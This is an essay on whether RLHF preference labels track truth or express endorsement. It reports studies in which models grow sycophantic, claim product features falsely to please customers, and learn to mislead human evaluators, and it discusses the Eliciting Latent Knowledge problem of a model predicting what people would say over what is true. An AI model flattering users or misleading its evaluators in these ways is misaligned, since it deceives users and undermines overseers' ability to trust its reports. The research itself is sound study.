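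Ordinary error would produce part of the increase. If 1% of the separate judgements were false alarms, and these occurred independently, an exchange that broke no rule would still have about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in 57 judgements. But such errors can't explain the whole increase, because between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, showed a statistically significant change, and the judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that surrounding rules can also legitimately affect how a rule applies. They still advise developers to check the consistency of such judges before using them as reward models, and they found that further training could substantially reduce the conflicts.

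Developers who want logical consistency can also impose it separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels comparisons such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" as "true" or "false", and forbids labelling both a comparison and its reverse "true". Reversing every label, so that lying is more harmless than honesty, would also satisfy this rule. The method therefore has to rely on what a pretrained language model has already learned about harmlessness to choose between the two sets of labels.

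## Reading the label as evidence of truth

Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. A developer can learn from them whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon only if the labels depend on whether it is visible, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room.

### Nozick's two conditionals

Robert Nozick described this kind of dependence in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he used it to say what knowledge is. On his account, someone with a true belief that p knows that p if two further conditions hold:

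- If p were false, she would not believe it.
- If p were true, she would believe it.

The second condition isn't automatic, because Nozick meant it to cover slightly different situations in which p is still true.

For labels, we can replace "believe" with "favour". An annotator who chose B because it was on the left favoured the true answer but fails the first condition, because she would have chosen B in that position regardless of what is visible from the Moon.

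Nozick qualified the first condition. A grandmother sees her grandson and knows that he is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine and she would believe them, so she seems to fail the condition. Nozick therefore held fixed the method by which she formed the belief, which was looking at him. An annotator who looks up NASA's page tracks the truth about the wall even if she would have got it wrong from memory. Because annotators use different methods, a developer should find out how they reached their choices as well as what they chose.

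### Measuring tracking

A developer can test whether preference labels track truth by using many statements. A single statement, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", isn't enough, because no one can change whether it is true and see if annotators change their minds. The developer collects yes-or-no questions with known answers and writes a "yes" and a "no" response to each in the same style, then counts how often annotators prefer "yes" when it is true and how often they prefer it when it is false.

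Suppose labelers prefer "yes" on 90% of the questions where it is true and on 20% of those where it is false. A label for "yes" is then 4.5 times as likely when "yes" is true. A developer who thought the two answers equally likely should become 82% confident in "yes" after seeing one such label. Suppose a second group likes agreeable answers and prefers "yes" on 95% of the questions where it is true and 90% of those where it is false. One of their labels should raise the developer's confidence from 50% to only 51%.

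This difference can be hard to see in a single accuracy figure. If "yes" were the true answer to 90% of the test questions, the first group would choose the true response 89% of the time and the second group 86.5%.

Both rates can also look good when annotators aren't tracking truth. If true responses are usually better written, annotators who judge only the prose will mostly choose true ones. But they would choose a well-written falsehood just as readily, so they fail Nozick's first condition. The developer will discover this only by varying the quality of the writing independently of its accuracy.

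### A generalisation without a property

Deflationists can say that labels track truth, even though this sounds like a relation between labels and a property they consider insubstantial. They use "true" here, as elsewhere, to generalise. "Annotators accept only truths" means that, for every p, annotators accept that p only if p. One instance is that annotators accept that the wall is visible from the Moon only if the wall is visible from the Moon. This instance mentions annotators and a wall but not truth, and it is false because some annotators accept the claim although the wall isn't visible.

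Acceptance and truth therefore remain different under deflationism. If annotators accepted nothing, it would be trivially true that for every p, if they accept that p, then p. A full statement of tracking therefore also needs the converse, that for every p the developer asks about, if p, then they accept that p. Nozick's conditionals generalise in the same way.

If, as the deflationist version holds, there is no expertise in truth as such, accurate labels on capital cities are little evidence that labels on drug doses are accurate. A developer would then have to test whether labels track the truth in each subject separately.

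### Condorcet's arithmetic

Developers who doubt individual annotators often collect several labels for a pair and take the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. If five annotators are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. That falls to 31.7% if each is right only 40% of the time. Adding annotators raises the first figure and lowers the second, which drops to about 2% with 101 annotators. On the Great Wall pair, 30 of 100 annotators chose the true answer, so the majority of five picked at random would have about a 16% chance of being right.

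The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated, but popular myths mislead many people about the same questions. Suppose 80% of the questions are ordinary ones, which each annotator gets right 85% of the time, and the other 20% concern myths, which each gets right 10% of the time. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 70%. Taking the majority of five raises overall accuracy to 78% but lowers accuracy on the myths to less than 1%.

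### Assertive answers

Annotators who can't check a claim quickly will look for other signs that it is true, such as a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group to score the same texts for overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did.

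The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way, and checked a sample of the responses for factual errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

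Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, since good responses may seem more assertive. The missed errors are better evidence that tone misleads people, although the researchers' own checks are not a perfectly neutral standard.

Annotators may learn little from a model's tone about whether it is right, because models can write confidently without good grounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) reports a test in which a GPT-4 model assessed political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. How assertively the model explained its verdicts bore little relation to its internal certainty.

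### Agreeable answers

Annotators can also prefer a response because it agrees with the user. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether annotators reward this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But annotators were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

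In another experiment, researchers paired two replies to a user who had stated a misconception, and did this for 266 misconceptions. One reply agreed persuasively with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This was a severe test, because each agreeing reply was the one a reward model had scored highest out of 4,096.

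Explaining the correction seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 partly on human labels, and it scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, though the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Response B about the Great Wall is close to a bare correction, so adding Alan Bean's report might improve its chances of being preferred more than hiring better annotators would.

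Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, and labels that track the truth should favour it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. They studied three datasets: Anthropic's; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. For each, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was less agreeable than the other from the share in which it was more agreeable. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, so annotators favoured agreement only slightly. But the figures vary with the user's claim:

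| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If the labels tracked validity, the top row would be positive and the bottom row negative. Only Community Alignment fits this pattern, and only weakly. When the user was wrong, Anthropic's annotators favoured agreement less but did not penalise it, while Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it more. The comparison is rough because the two rows concern different kinds of claim and because a language model made the judgements. On a test sample, the model matched the majority verdict of three people 92% of the time.

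Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid and still teach the model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

### When a preference for agreement becomes a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when annotators' preferences will lead a reward model to favour agreement. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. They convert the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing response in each pair into log-odds and average these over the pairs. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing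 responses a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

Annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce negative average log-odds for it. Suppose 60% prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% do in the tenth, perhaps because that response recommends something dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −3.89 in the tenth, so the average is −0.02 and the reward model will slightly favour correction.

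Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, the answers became more sycophantic and less truthful on those prompts, and the opposite happened on the others.

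They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person may share the misconception it contains. ChatGPT's rating buttons collect labels this way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

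The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can reward flattery, but weaker evidence about preference labels, because users, unlike annotators, have no guidelines to follow and aren't paid to check facts. OpenAI's main reward probably drew on annotators' labels, and if so, those labels may even have limited the flattery.

### Tracking in a trained model's claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's own statements tracked the truth. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no regard for truth. In the study, Llama-3-8b acted as a shopping assistant. It had information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, but the customer could see only the price. The researchers compared the model with a version tuned with RLHF towards customers' immediate satisfaction.

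Before this tuning, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't. Afterwards the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. A customer could treat the original model's claim as fairly strong evidence, since the model was 7.4 times as likely to make it when it was true as when it was false. After tuning, the model was only 1.4 times as likely to do so. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before tuning and 84.5% afterwards.

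The model apparently still had the information. Liang and colleagues estimated its internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, and they attribute the change mainly to what it would claim, not to confusion about the facts. We would expect this result if labels express approval and the truth often disappoints customers. Customers would presumably have given different ratings if they had later learned that the product lacked the feature, so the result doesn't show what effect labels would have if people knew the facts when giving them.

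### Wen and colleagues' experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training undermines people's judgements even when they are asked directly whether an answer is correct. They used small models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked them.

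They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each question and could refer to the story. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
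|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the questions, both models made up evidence, but people found the trained model's evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests the students thought of.

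In the second row of the table, the readers' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, which is worse than guessing. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, taking the majority answer of five readers would have raised accuracy to 63% before training but lowered it to 34% afterwards.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original study's code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the story. A model that couldn't find the right answer could therefore raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively, and in the critics' reproduction it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

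The critics then repeated the training on questions, using the reward model based on general preferences. They supplied the full stories, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, though the choice of model or the added reasoning must explain some of it.

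*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team, who point out that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source.

The second reply has some force, because annotators often judge claims they can't check. But the human evaluators in the experiment could consult the story, so the reward model was worse informed than the people it stood in for. The reply also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. The critics did not repeat the human study, and its results still show that people became worse at judging these particular models, though they no longer show that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna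 and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment provides little evidence of how often models act on it.

### Feedback that made models more accurate

The rise to 72% is striking because it came from a reward model trained on general preferences. In an older example, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement may come from the demonstrations rather than the preference labels.

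Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in Claude 2's reward model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The results improved further when they put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model had apparently learned more about truthfulness from the labels than its ordinary scores reflected.

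These results fit Condorcet's jury theorem. If annotators recognise the truth more often than not, most of their labels will favour it, and training on them can make a model more accurate than the annotators are individually. But training will tend to reproduce any mistake that most annotators share.

### Predicting annotators or reporting the truth

A model may learn to repeat its annotators' mistakes even when it has information that would correct them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu pose this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, but a thief could place a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The system may detect that the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong.

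To find out what information the system has, its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", using answers from people who watched the footage. The reporter could learn to state that information or to predict what people would say. Both strategies fit the data equally well when people answer correctly. When a thief has fooled the camera, people say the diamond is there, and only predicting what they would say matches their answer.

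Preference labels can create the same incentive. Suppose annotators choose the true response in 900 pairs out of 1,000 and the myth in the other 100. A reward model that always favours the truth agrees with 900 of their labels, while one that predicts their choices agrees with all 1,000. On the Great Wall pair, the fitted lead of 0.85 for A, the myth, gives an average loss of 0.61 per label, while an equal lead for B, the true answer, would give 0.95. Training therefore penalises the reward model for favouring the true answer on this pair, and a better-informed model that used its knowledge to predict annotators would favour the myth more reliably.

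This happens only if the errors are predictable. If the 100 mistakes had fallen on random pairs, no model could have predicted them, and favouring the truth would have fitted the labels as well as any strategy could. But a model can predict errors caused by myths, persuasive tone or the limits of what an annotator can check in three minutes.

Checking the labels and removing the wrong ones would only make reporting the truth fit the data as well as predicting the annotators does. The outcome would then depend on which strategy was easier for the model to learn. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a method that would work in the worst case, and does not claim that existing models already predict annotators. The shopping assistant's behaviour resembles the problem because it kept track of the facts but made the claims that pleased customers. However, it could have learned to make cheerful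 claims without any model of the people who rated it.

The problem also affects an argument that human feedback can give language models beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) holds that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. By this definition, a pretrained model's internal states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world, because their job is to help predict text, and a false representation may do that well. But human feedback can reward truthful answers, and the paper argues that truth can then become a standard for the states that produce them.

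This works only if the feedback rewards truthfulness. On the Great Wall question, a state that represents the wall as visible from the Moon helps the model earn a higher reward, so the state is not mistaken by the standard of this training. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that feedback need not be perfect to give a state the function of being true. They would still have to explain why its function is to be true rather than to match what annotators accept, since every true answer that the labels rewarded was also one that an annotator preferred.

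## How labelling differs from endorsing what someone says

If John says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and Mary replies "That's true", she has agreed with one statement by one person, and anyone in the room can ask her how she knows. An annotator who marks the same sentence on a screen is in a different position, but the endorsement reading treats the two acts as alike. Its plausibility therefore depends on how much the differences matter and whether a developer could remove them.

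Philosophers of language sort speech acts into types, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion describes several of them. Mary's reply is an *assentive*, in which a speaker agrees with what someone else has said. A preference label looks more like what J. L. Austin called a *verdictive*, such as a judge's verdict, because the annotator decides between two candidate responses. If she belongs to a panel with authority over the system, her label looks more like a vote, which doesn't require her to accept any statement.

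A label also doesn't fit easily into the main accounts of assertion. Some accounts define assertion by the effect the speaker intends to have on the hearer's mind. An annotator intends the developer to record her choice, but she rarely intends anyone to believe what the chosen response says, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Other accounts define assertion by how it changes the relation between speaker and hearer, for instance by making the speaker answerable for what she says, but choosing a response usually changes very little between the annotator and anyone else.

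### Choosing between two false answers

Suppose both responses say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and one adds that it is visible from Mars too. An annotator who has read Alan Bean's report knows that both are wrong, but she has to choose one and will probably choose the one with the smaller error. This doesn't mean she agrees with it, just as saying that John is nearer the truth than Peter doesn't mean agreeing with John. Her label still has the same effect on the fitted scores as one from an annotator who believed the whole response.

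How often this matters depends on the data. If one response in five contains a false statement, and errors are independent, both responses are free of error in 64% of pairs and both contain an error in 4%. Only the remaining 32% contain one accurate response and one inaccurate one. The proportion may well be lower in practice, because developers often take both responses from the same model, which tends to repeat its mistakes.

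Even when one of the two answers must be true, an annotator may choose A while leaning only slightly towards it. A forced choice is therefore a serious obstacle to inferring endorsement, but also the easiest to remove. The developer can ask about each response separately, allow "no" and "not sure" as answers, and still ask for the comparison as well.

### One mark for a whole response

In conversation, people can agree with part of what someone says. If John says that the Great Wall is in China, is very long and is visible from the Moon, Mary can reply "Yes, apart from the last bit." A labeller who chooses between two responses can't mark such exceptions. If a response makes ten statements, there are 1,024 possible combinations of accepting and rejecting them, and a single choice rules out few of these. The same choice also has to reflect the labeller's view of tone and length.

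Statistics can recover some of the information that labels leave out. Sharma and colleagues, for example, estimated how strongly truthfulness and other features affected annotators' choices across thousands of response pairs. But these estimates are averages, so they don't show which statements a particular annotator accepted in a particular response.

Marking each statement separately would fix most of this problem, but two responses with ten statements each would need 20 marks instead of one, so a developer might do this only for factual prompts. It would also miss some errors. Suppose a response to the question about the wall says only "Many people report that it is visible from the Moon." The statement is true, but as an answer it suggests that the wall is visible. H. P. Grice called this an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without asserting it. Annotators who mark each statement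 should therefore also mark whether the whole response would leave a user with a false belief.

### Paid, anonymous and speaking for a company

Annotators usually work for money, and users never learn who they are, but people can still assert things under those conditions. A doctor who tells a patient "It's cancer" is earning a salary, and someone can make an accusation in an anonymous letter. The expectations that follow an assertion matter more. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, people expect an adult who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, not contradict it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported.

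In most annotation tasks, nobody challenges the annotator's label or comes back to her when better evidence turns up. The PRISM participant who scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 never had to reconcile the three scores. The commitment that Brandom considers essential to assertion is therefore weak or absent. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots respond impressively well to challenges and new evidence, so it may be easier to get a defence of response A from the model that wrote it than from the annotator who preferred it.

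An annotator could defend her choice if someone asked, so a developer can remove much of the difference between labelling and endorsing by changing the task. The developer could ask for reasons, let annotators withdraw a label, and later show some of them contrary evidence. HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, includes justifications that annotators wrote for their preferences. However, people who expect to justify a choice may pick whichever response is easiest to defend.

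An annotator may answer for the company rather than for herself. Williams and Bayne summarise an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that people can speak for others in two ways. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys what that person asserts. A representative with freedom to interpret makes her own assertions about what the person she represents believes. Under Coyne's extension model, the annotator resembles the representative, so if asked to defend her label, she will defend a claim about what the designers would choose. To learn what she accepts herself, the developer has to ask her to answer for herself.

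### When annotators disagree

Mary and anyone who contradicts her have a dispute to settle. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), the philosopher Huw Price argues that having such a dispute depends on treating truth as a standard beyond sincerity and good grounds. He imagines speakers who criticise one another for being insincere, or for holding opinions that they lack grounds for by their own standards, but never simply for being wrong. They could state opposite opinions about the wall without trying to resolve the difference, much as people do with their favourite colours. Real speakers treat those who disagree with them as mistaken, and this friction gives them a reason to argue and look for evidence.

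Preference data contain almost none of this friction. Annotators typically work alone and don't find out that others chose differently. The Bradley–Terry formula treats their disagreement as random variation, regardless of which group is wrong.

In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), Crispin Wright describes two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but disagree about how much that is. At least one of them must have miscalculated, pressed the wrong keys on their phone or used a faulty phone. A 12% tip on an $85 bill is $10.20. If most annotators preferred a response that gave $12, a reward model fitted to their labels would score it above a response that gave the correct amount.

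Other disagreements may involve no error. In *Faultless disagreement*, Kolbel considers two men who disagree about which of two women is prettier, and argues that perhaps nothing either could learn should change his mind. If he is right, Price's standard has exceptions, and a choice between two poems about a goldfish could well be one of them. But Kolbel adds that some disputes about taste rest on a mistake, such as when one man has forgotten what one of the women looked like. An annotator who skimmed one of the poems is in a similar position.

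A developer therefore cannot sort the pairs by topic alone. It could ask annotators, "If someone else chose the other response, has one of you made a mistake?" We expect most people to say yes about the tip and no about the poems. An annotator who chose A and says no about the wall was probably judging the prose.

If annotators say yes, the developer can show them the opposite choice with its reasons and let them reconsider. It should also keep the original labels, because people who defer to a confident majority no longer supply independent evidence. This difference is serious for factual questions, but it arises mostly from how developers collect and combine labels. It has little to do with what annotators think, since many of the 70 would readily have said that the 30 were wrong.

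### Does a language model assert anything?

In all of these comparisons, the annotator had something to agree with. But Strawson's "ditto" expresses agreement only if someone has said something, and it isn't clear that a language model says anything when it produces text.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, roughly meaning that the outputs' purpose is to be true or informative. The speaker must also be open to *sanction* by those it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A pretrained model's outputs have no descriptive function, since they need only be probable continuations of a text. Further training for correctness may give them this function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that the model still isn't open to sanction.

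As Williams and Bayne explain, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and RLHF may make models sensitive to these assessments. But losing credibility is bad for a model only if it has interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. Butlin and Viebahn compare the model to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it doesn't assert that the room is warm, and pressing the button doesn't punish it.

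Annotators know that developers check their work, and they can lose their jobs over poor results. But developers often check whether annotators agree with the developer's own staff or with each other. If the designers believed the myth, an annotator would lose credibility by choosing the true answer. She can be penalised, but not for being wrong about the wall, which is the fault that matters in an assertion.

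What the labels express also affects whether a model meets the requirements for assertion. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding that models only predict words because their pretraining rewarded prediction. Later training, including training on responses that people have ranked, optimises them for other functions. But if people ranked the responses by how much they liked them, the new function may be to please. The model would then be sensitive to its popularity rather than its credibility. We therefore can't argue that the labels endorsed the model's assertions by assuming that it was making assertions, because the labels may determine whether it learns to assert anything.

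*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models trained with RLHF systematically make assertions without access to any justification. Its example is a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" although it can't see a calendar. The paper argues that the model thereby claims knowledge and leads the user to rely on it. Users may well rely on the statement, but they also rely on clocks, which don't assert anything. The paper holds that asserting something carries commitments, so it would need to show that the model can bear them. Producing a sentence that looks like an assertion doesn't show this.

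### The argument from respect

Mahrad Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion to Butlin and Viebahn's by a different route. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from Grice's view that conversation is a cooperative activity. He argues as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
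2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. This requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

The second step needs the most support. Almotahari argues that respect within a joint activity creates a duty to return it, since otherwise one person would benefit from the other's efforts without doing a fair share. A person who walks away from a friend mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but owes a chatbot nothing for closing the browser tab while it is answering. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it respect in return, so it doesn't have any. Almotahari knows that some people feel they should be polite to chatbots.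 He compares this to players' discomfort at mistreating animals in a video game, which doesn't show that they think the animals are real.

Almotahari infers what a model can do from what we owe it, and the inference is doubtful. He suggests that we owe models nothing because rudeness can't harm them. If so, closing the tab would be harmless even if the model were excellently disposed to take account of what its user wanted to know. He could reply that a disposition that creates no duty isn't respect, but he would then have to explain why a listener can gain knowledge in the ordinary human way only from a speaker who can be wronged. He points out that learning that a speaker was indifferent to our goal would undermine our reason to believe her. This shows that speakers should care about getting things right for us, but not that they must be vulnerable.

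The conclusion also covers only "assertion" in Almotahari's strict sense, which is speech that passes on knowledge through cooperation. He allows that very young children assert things in an everyday sense without being cooperative speakers. Adults often say "That's right" to young children, so agreeing with someone may not require that they assert anything in the strict sense.

Even so, his account of conversation points to another difference between labelling and Mary's reply. Mary is talking with John, so she should consider what he wants from the conversation. An annotator has obligations to whoever set the task, but none to the response she passes over or the model that wrote it.

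### Proxies and toddlers

Perhaps the annotator agrees with a person or company behind the model. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that people or companies, if anyone, are responsible for a machine's speech. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Similarly, a chatbot might make *proxy assertions* for its developer.

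Williams and Bayne object that usually no one obviously fills the father's role, since a chatbot generates its replies without anyone deciding what it should say. The proposal works better when an organisation has adopted a system's output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. But Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between conduits and representatives raises a problem even in that case. If the system is only a conduit, the proposal makes it too much like a talking clock. If it is a representative, it makes assertions about what the department thinks, so it must meet all the requirements that the proposal was meant to avoid.

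A simpler objection applies at the labelling stage. The developer shows the labeller two responses, one stating that the wall is visible from the Moon and the other that it isn't. If the model were the developer's proxy, the developer would be asserting both. But the developer is asking which answer to encourage, so the responses are more like two unsigned drafts of a letter. The same objection applies if the model speaks for itself, because a single model often writes both responses. So even if chatbots make assertions to their users, the responses in a comparison probably aren't assertions. A user who rates the only answer she received is closer to Mary's position.

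Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a character who can assert things. An annotator who agrees with the chatbot would then be agreeing with a fictional speaker. This view doesn't require a real speaker, but Williams and Bayne think it ignores real differences between chatbots and calculators. It also doesn't explain how an annotator who joins in the game can form a true or false belief about a real wall.

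Williams and Bayne prefer to say chatbots make *proto-assertions*. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", she may only partly understand what she is saying and barely grasp the norms of assertion. They think she is on the way to asserting, as a child taking a few hesitant steps is on the way to walking. They think chatbots also have some of the abilities needed for assertion, to some degree. For example, researchers found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true, and could make the models treat false statements as true by altering these patterns. The evidence that models can reason about what other people think is weaker.

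Green and Michel doubt that anyone can perform a speech act to a degree, because a person has either promised or not. Williams and Bayne can accept this for adults who have mastered the practice and still deny it for learners. Their view also lets them answer the thermometer example. The thermometer responds to complaints, but it can't explain or defend a reading, or switch from stating things to asking questions or telling stories.

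If they are right, the same click on the same sentence comes closer to agreement as models acquire more of these abilities, even if the annotator's thinking doesn't change. This odd-sounding result is coherent because agreeing with someone requires another party as well as a sentence.

### Accepting a sentence that nobody asserted

A defender of the endorsement reading can reply that none of this matters, because people can accept a sentence whoever or whatever produced it. Williams and Bayne use the example of ants that happen to spell out "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand to show that a meaningful sentence needn't be an assertion. Someone who walks past can still read the sentence, recognise that N'Djamena is the capital, and say "That's true."

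A true-or-false quiz works in the same way. A contestant who answers "true" to "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" wrongly accepts that the wall is visible, even though the person who wrote the card wasn't claiming that it is. The reply therefore succeeds for belief. An annotator can accept what A states even if language models never assert anything, and better models wouldn't change this.

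Treating a label as endorsement works less well for sentences that depend on who is speaking. Suppose a response reads "In my opinion, the poem about the ocean is better." The annotator may prefer the same poem, but if the model has no opinions, she can't truthfully accept that the model holds this opinion. Apologies and promises raise the same difficulty. A developer who wants to know what annotators accept should leave such sentences out or restate them without the first person.

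The reply also leaves the annotator as the only person who can answer for the statement. When Mary agrees with John, she may be relying partly on his authority, and someone who doubts her can go to him. If nobody asserted A, the annotator can't refer a doubter to anyone else. She might say that she trusts the model as she would a clock, which asserts nothing but still lets people learn the time. Almotahari suggests that models may pass on knowledge in this way. But the annotator would need evidence that the model is reliable, which the developer may not have while training is still under way. Without that evidence, sincerely endorsing A makes her the first person to vouch for it. That is a greater responsibility than Mary's, and the usual task doesn't ask her to accept it.

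Two recent papers trace the problem with model outputs to this missing responsibility. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that models may correctly refer to things in the world and still produce false or unstable claims, so he focuses on commitment and accountability. In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) wants automated outputs used in public justification to rest on grounds that others can challenge, not just on confidence.

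A developer can bring labelling closer to endorsement by having a person make the statement being labelled. For example, one annotator writes "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" in her own name and gives her source, and a second annotator marks whether she agrees. If the second annotator marks that she agrees, her label is very close to saying "That's true", because a person has made the statement and anyone who doubts it can ask the first annotator how she knows.

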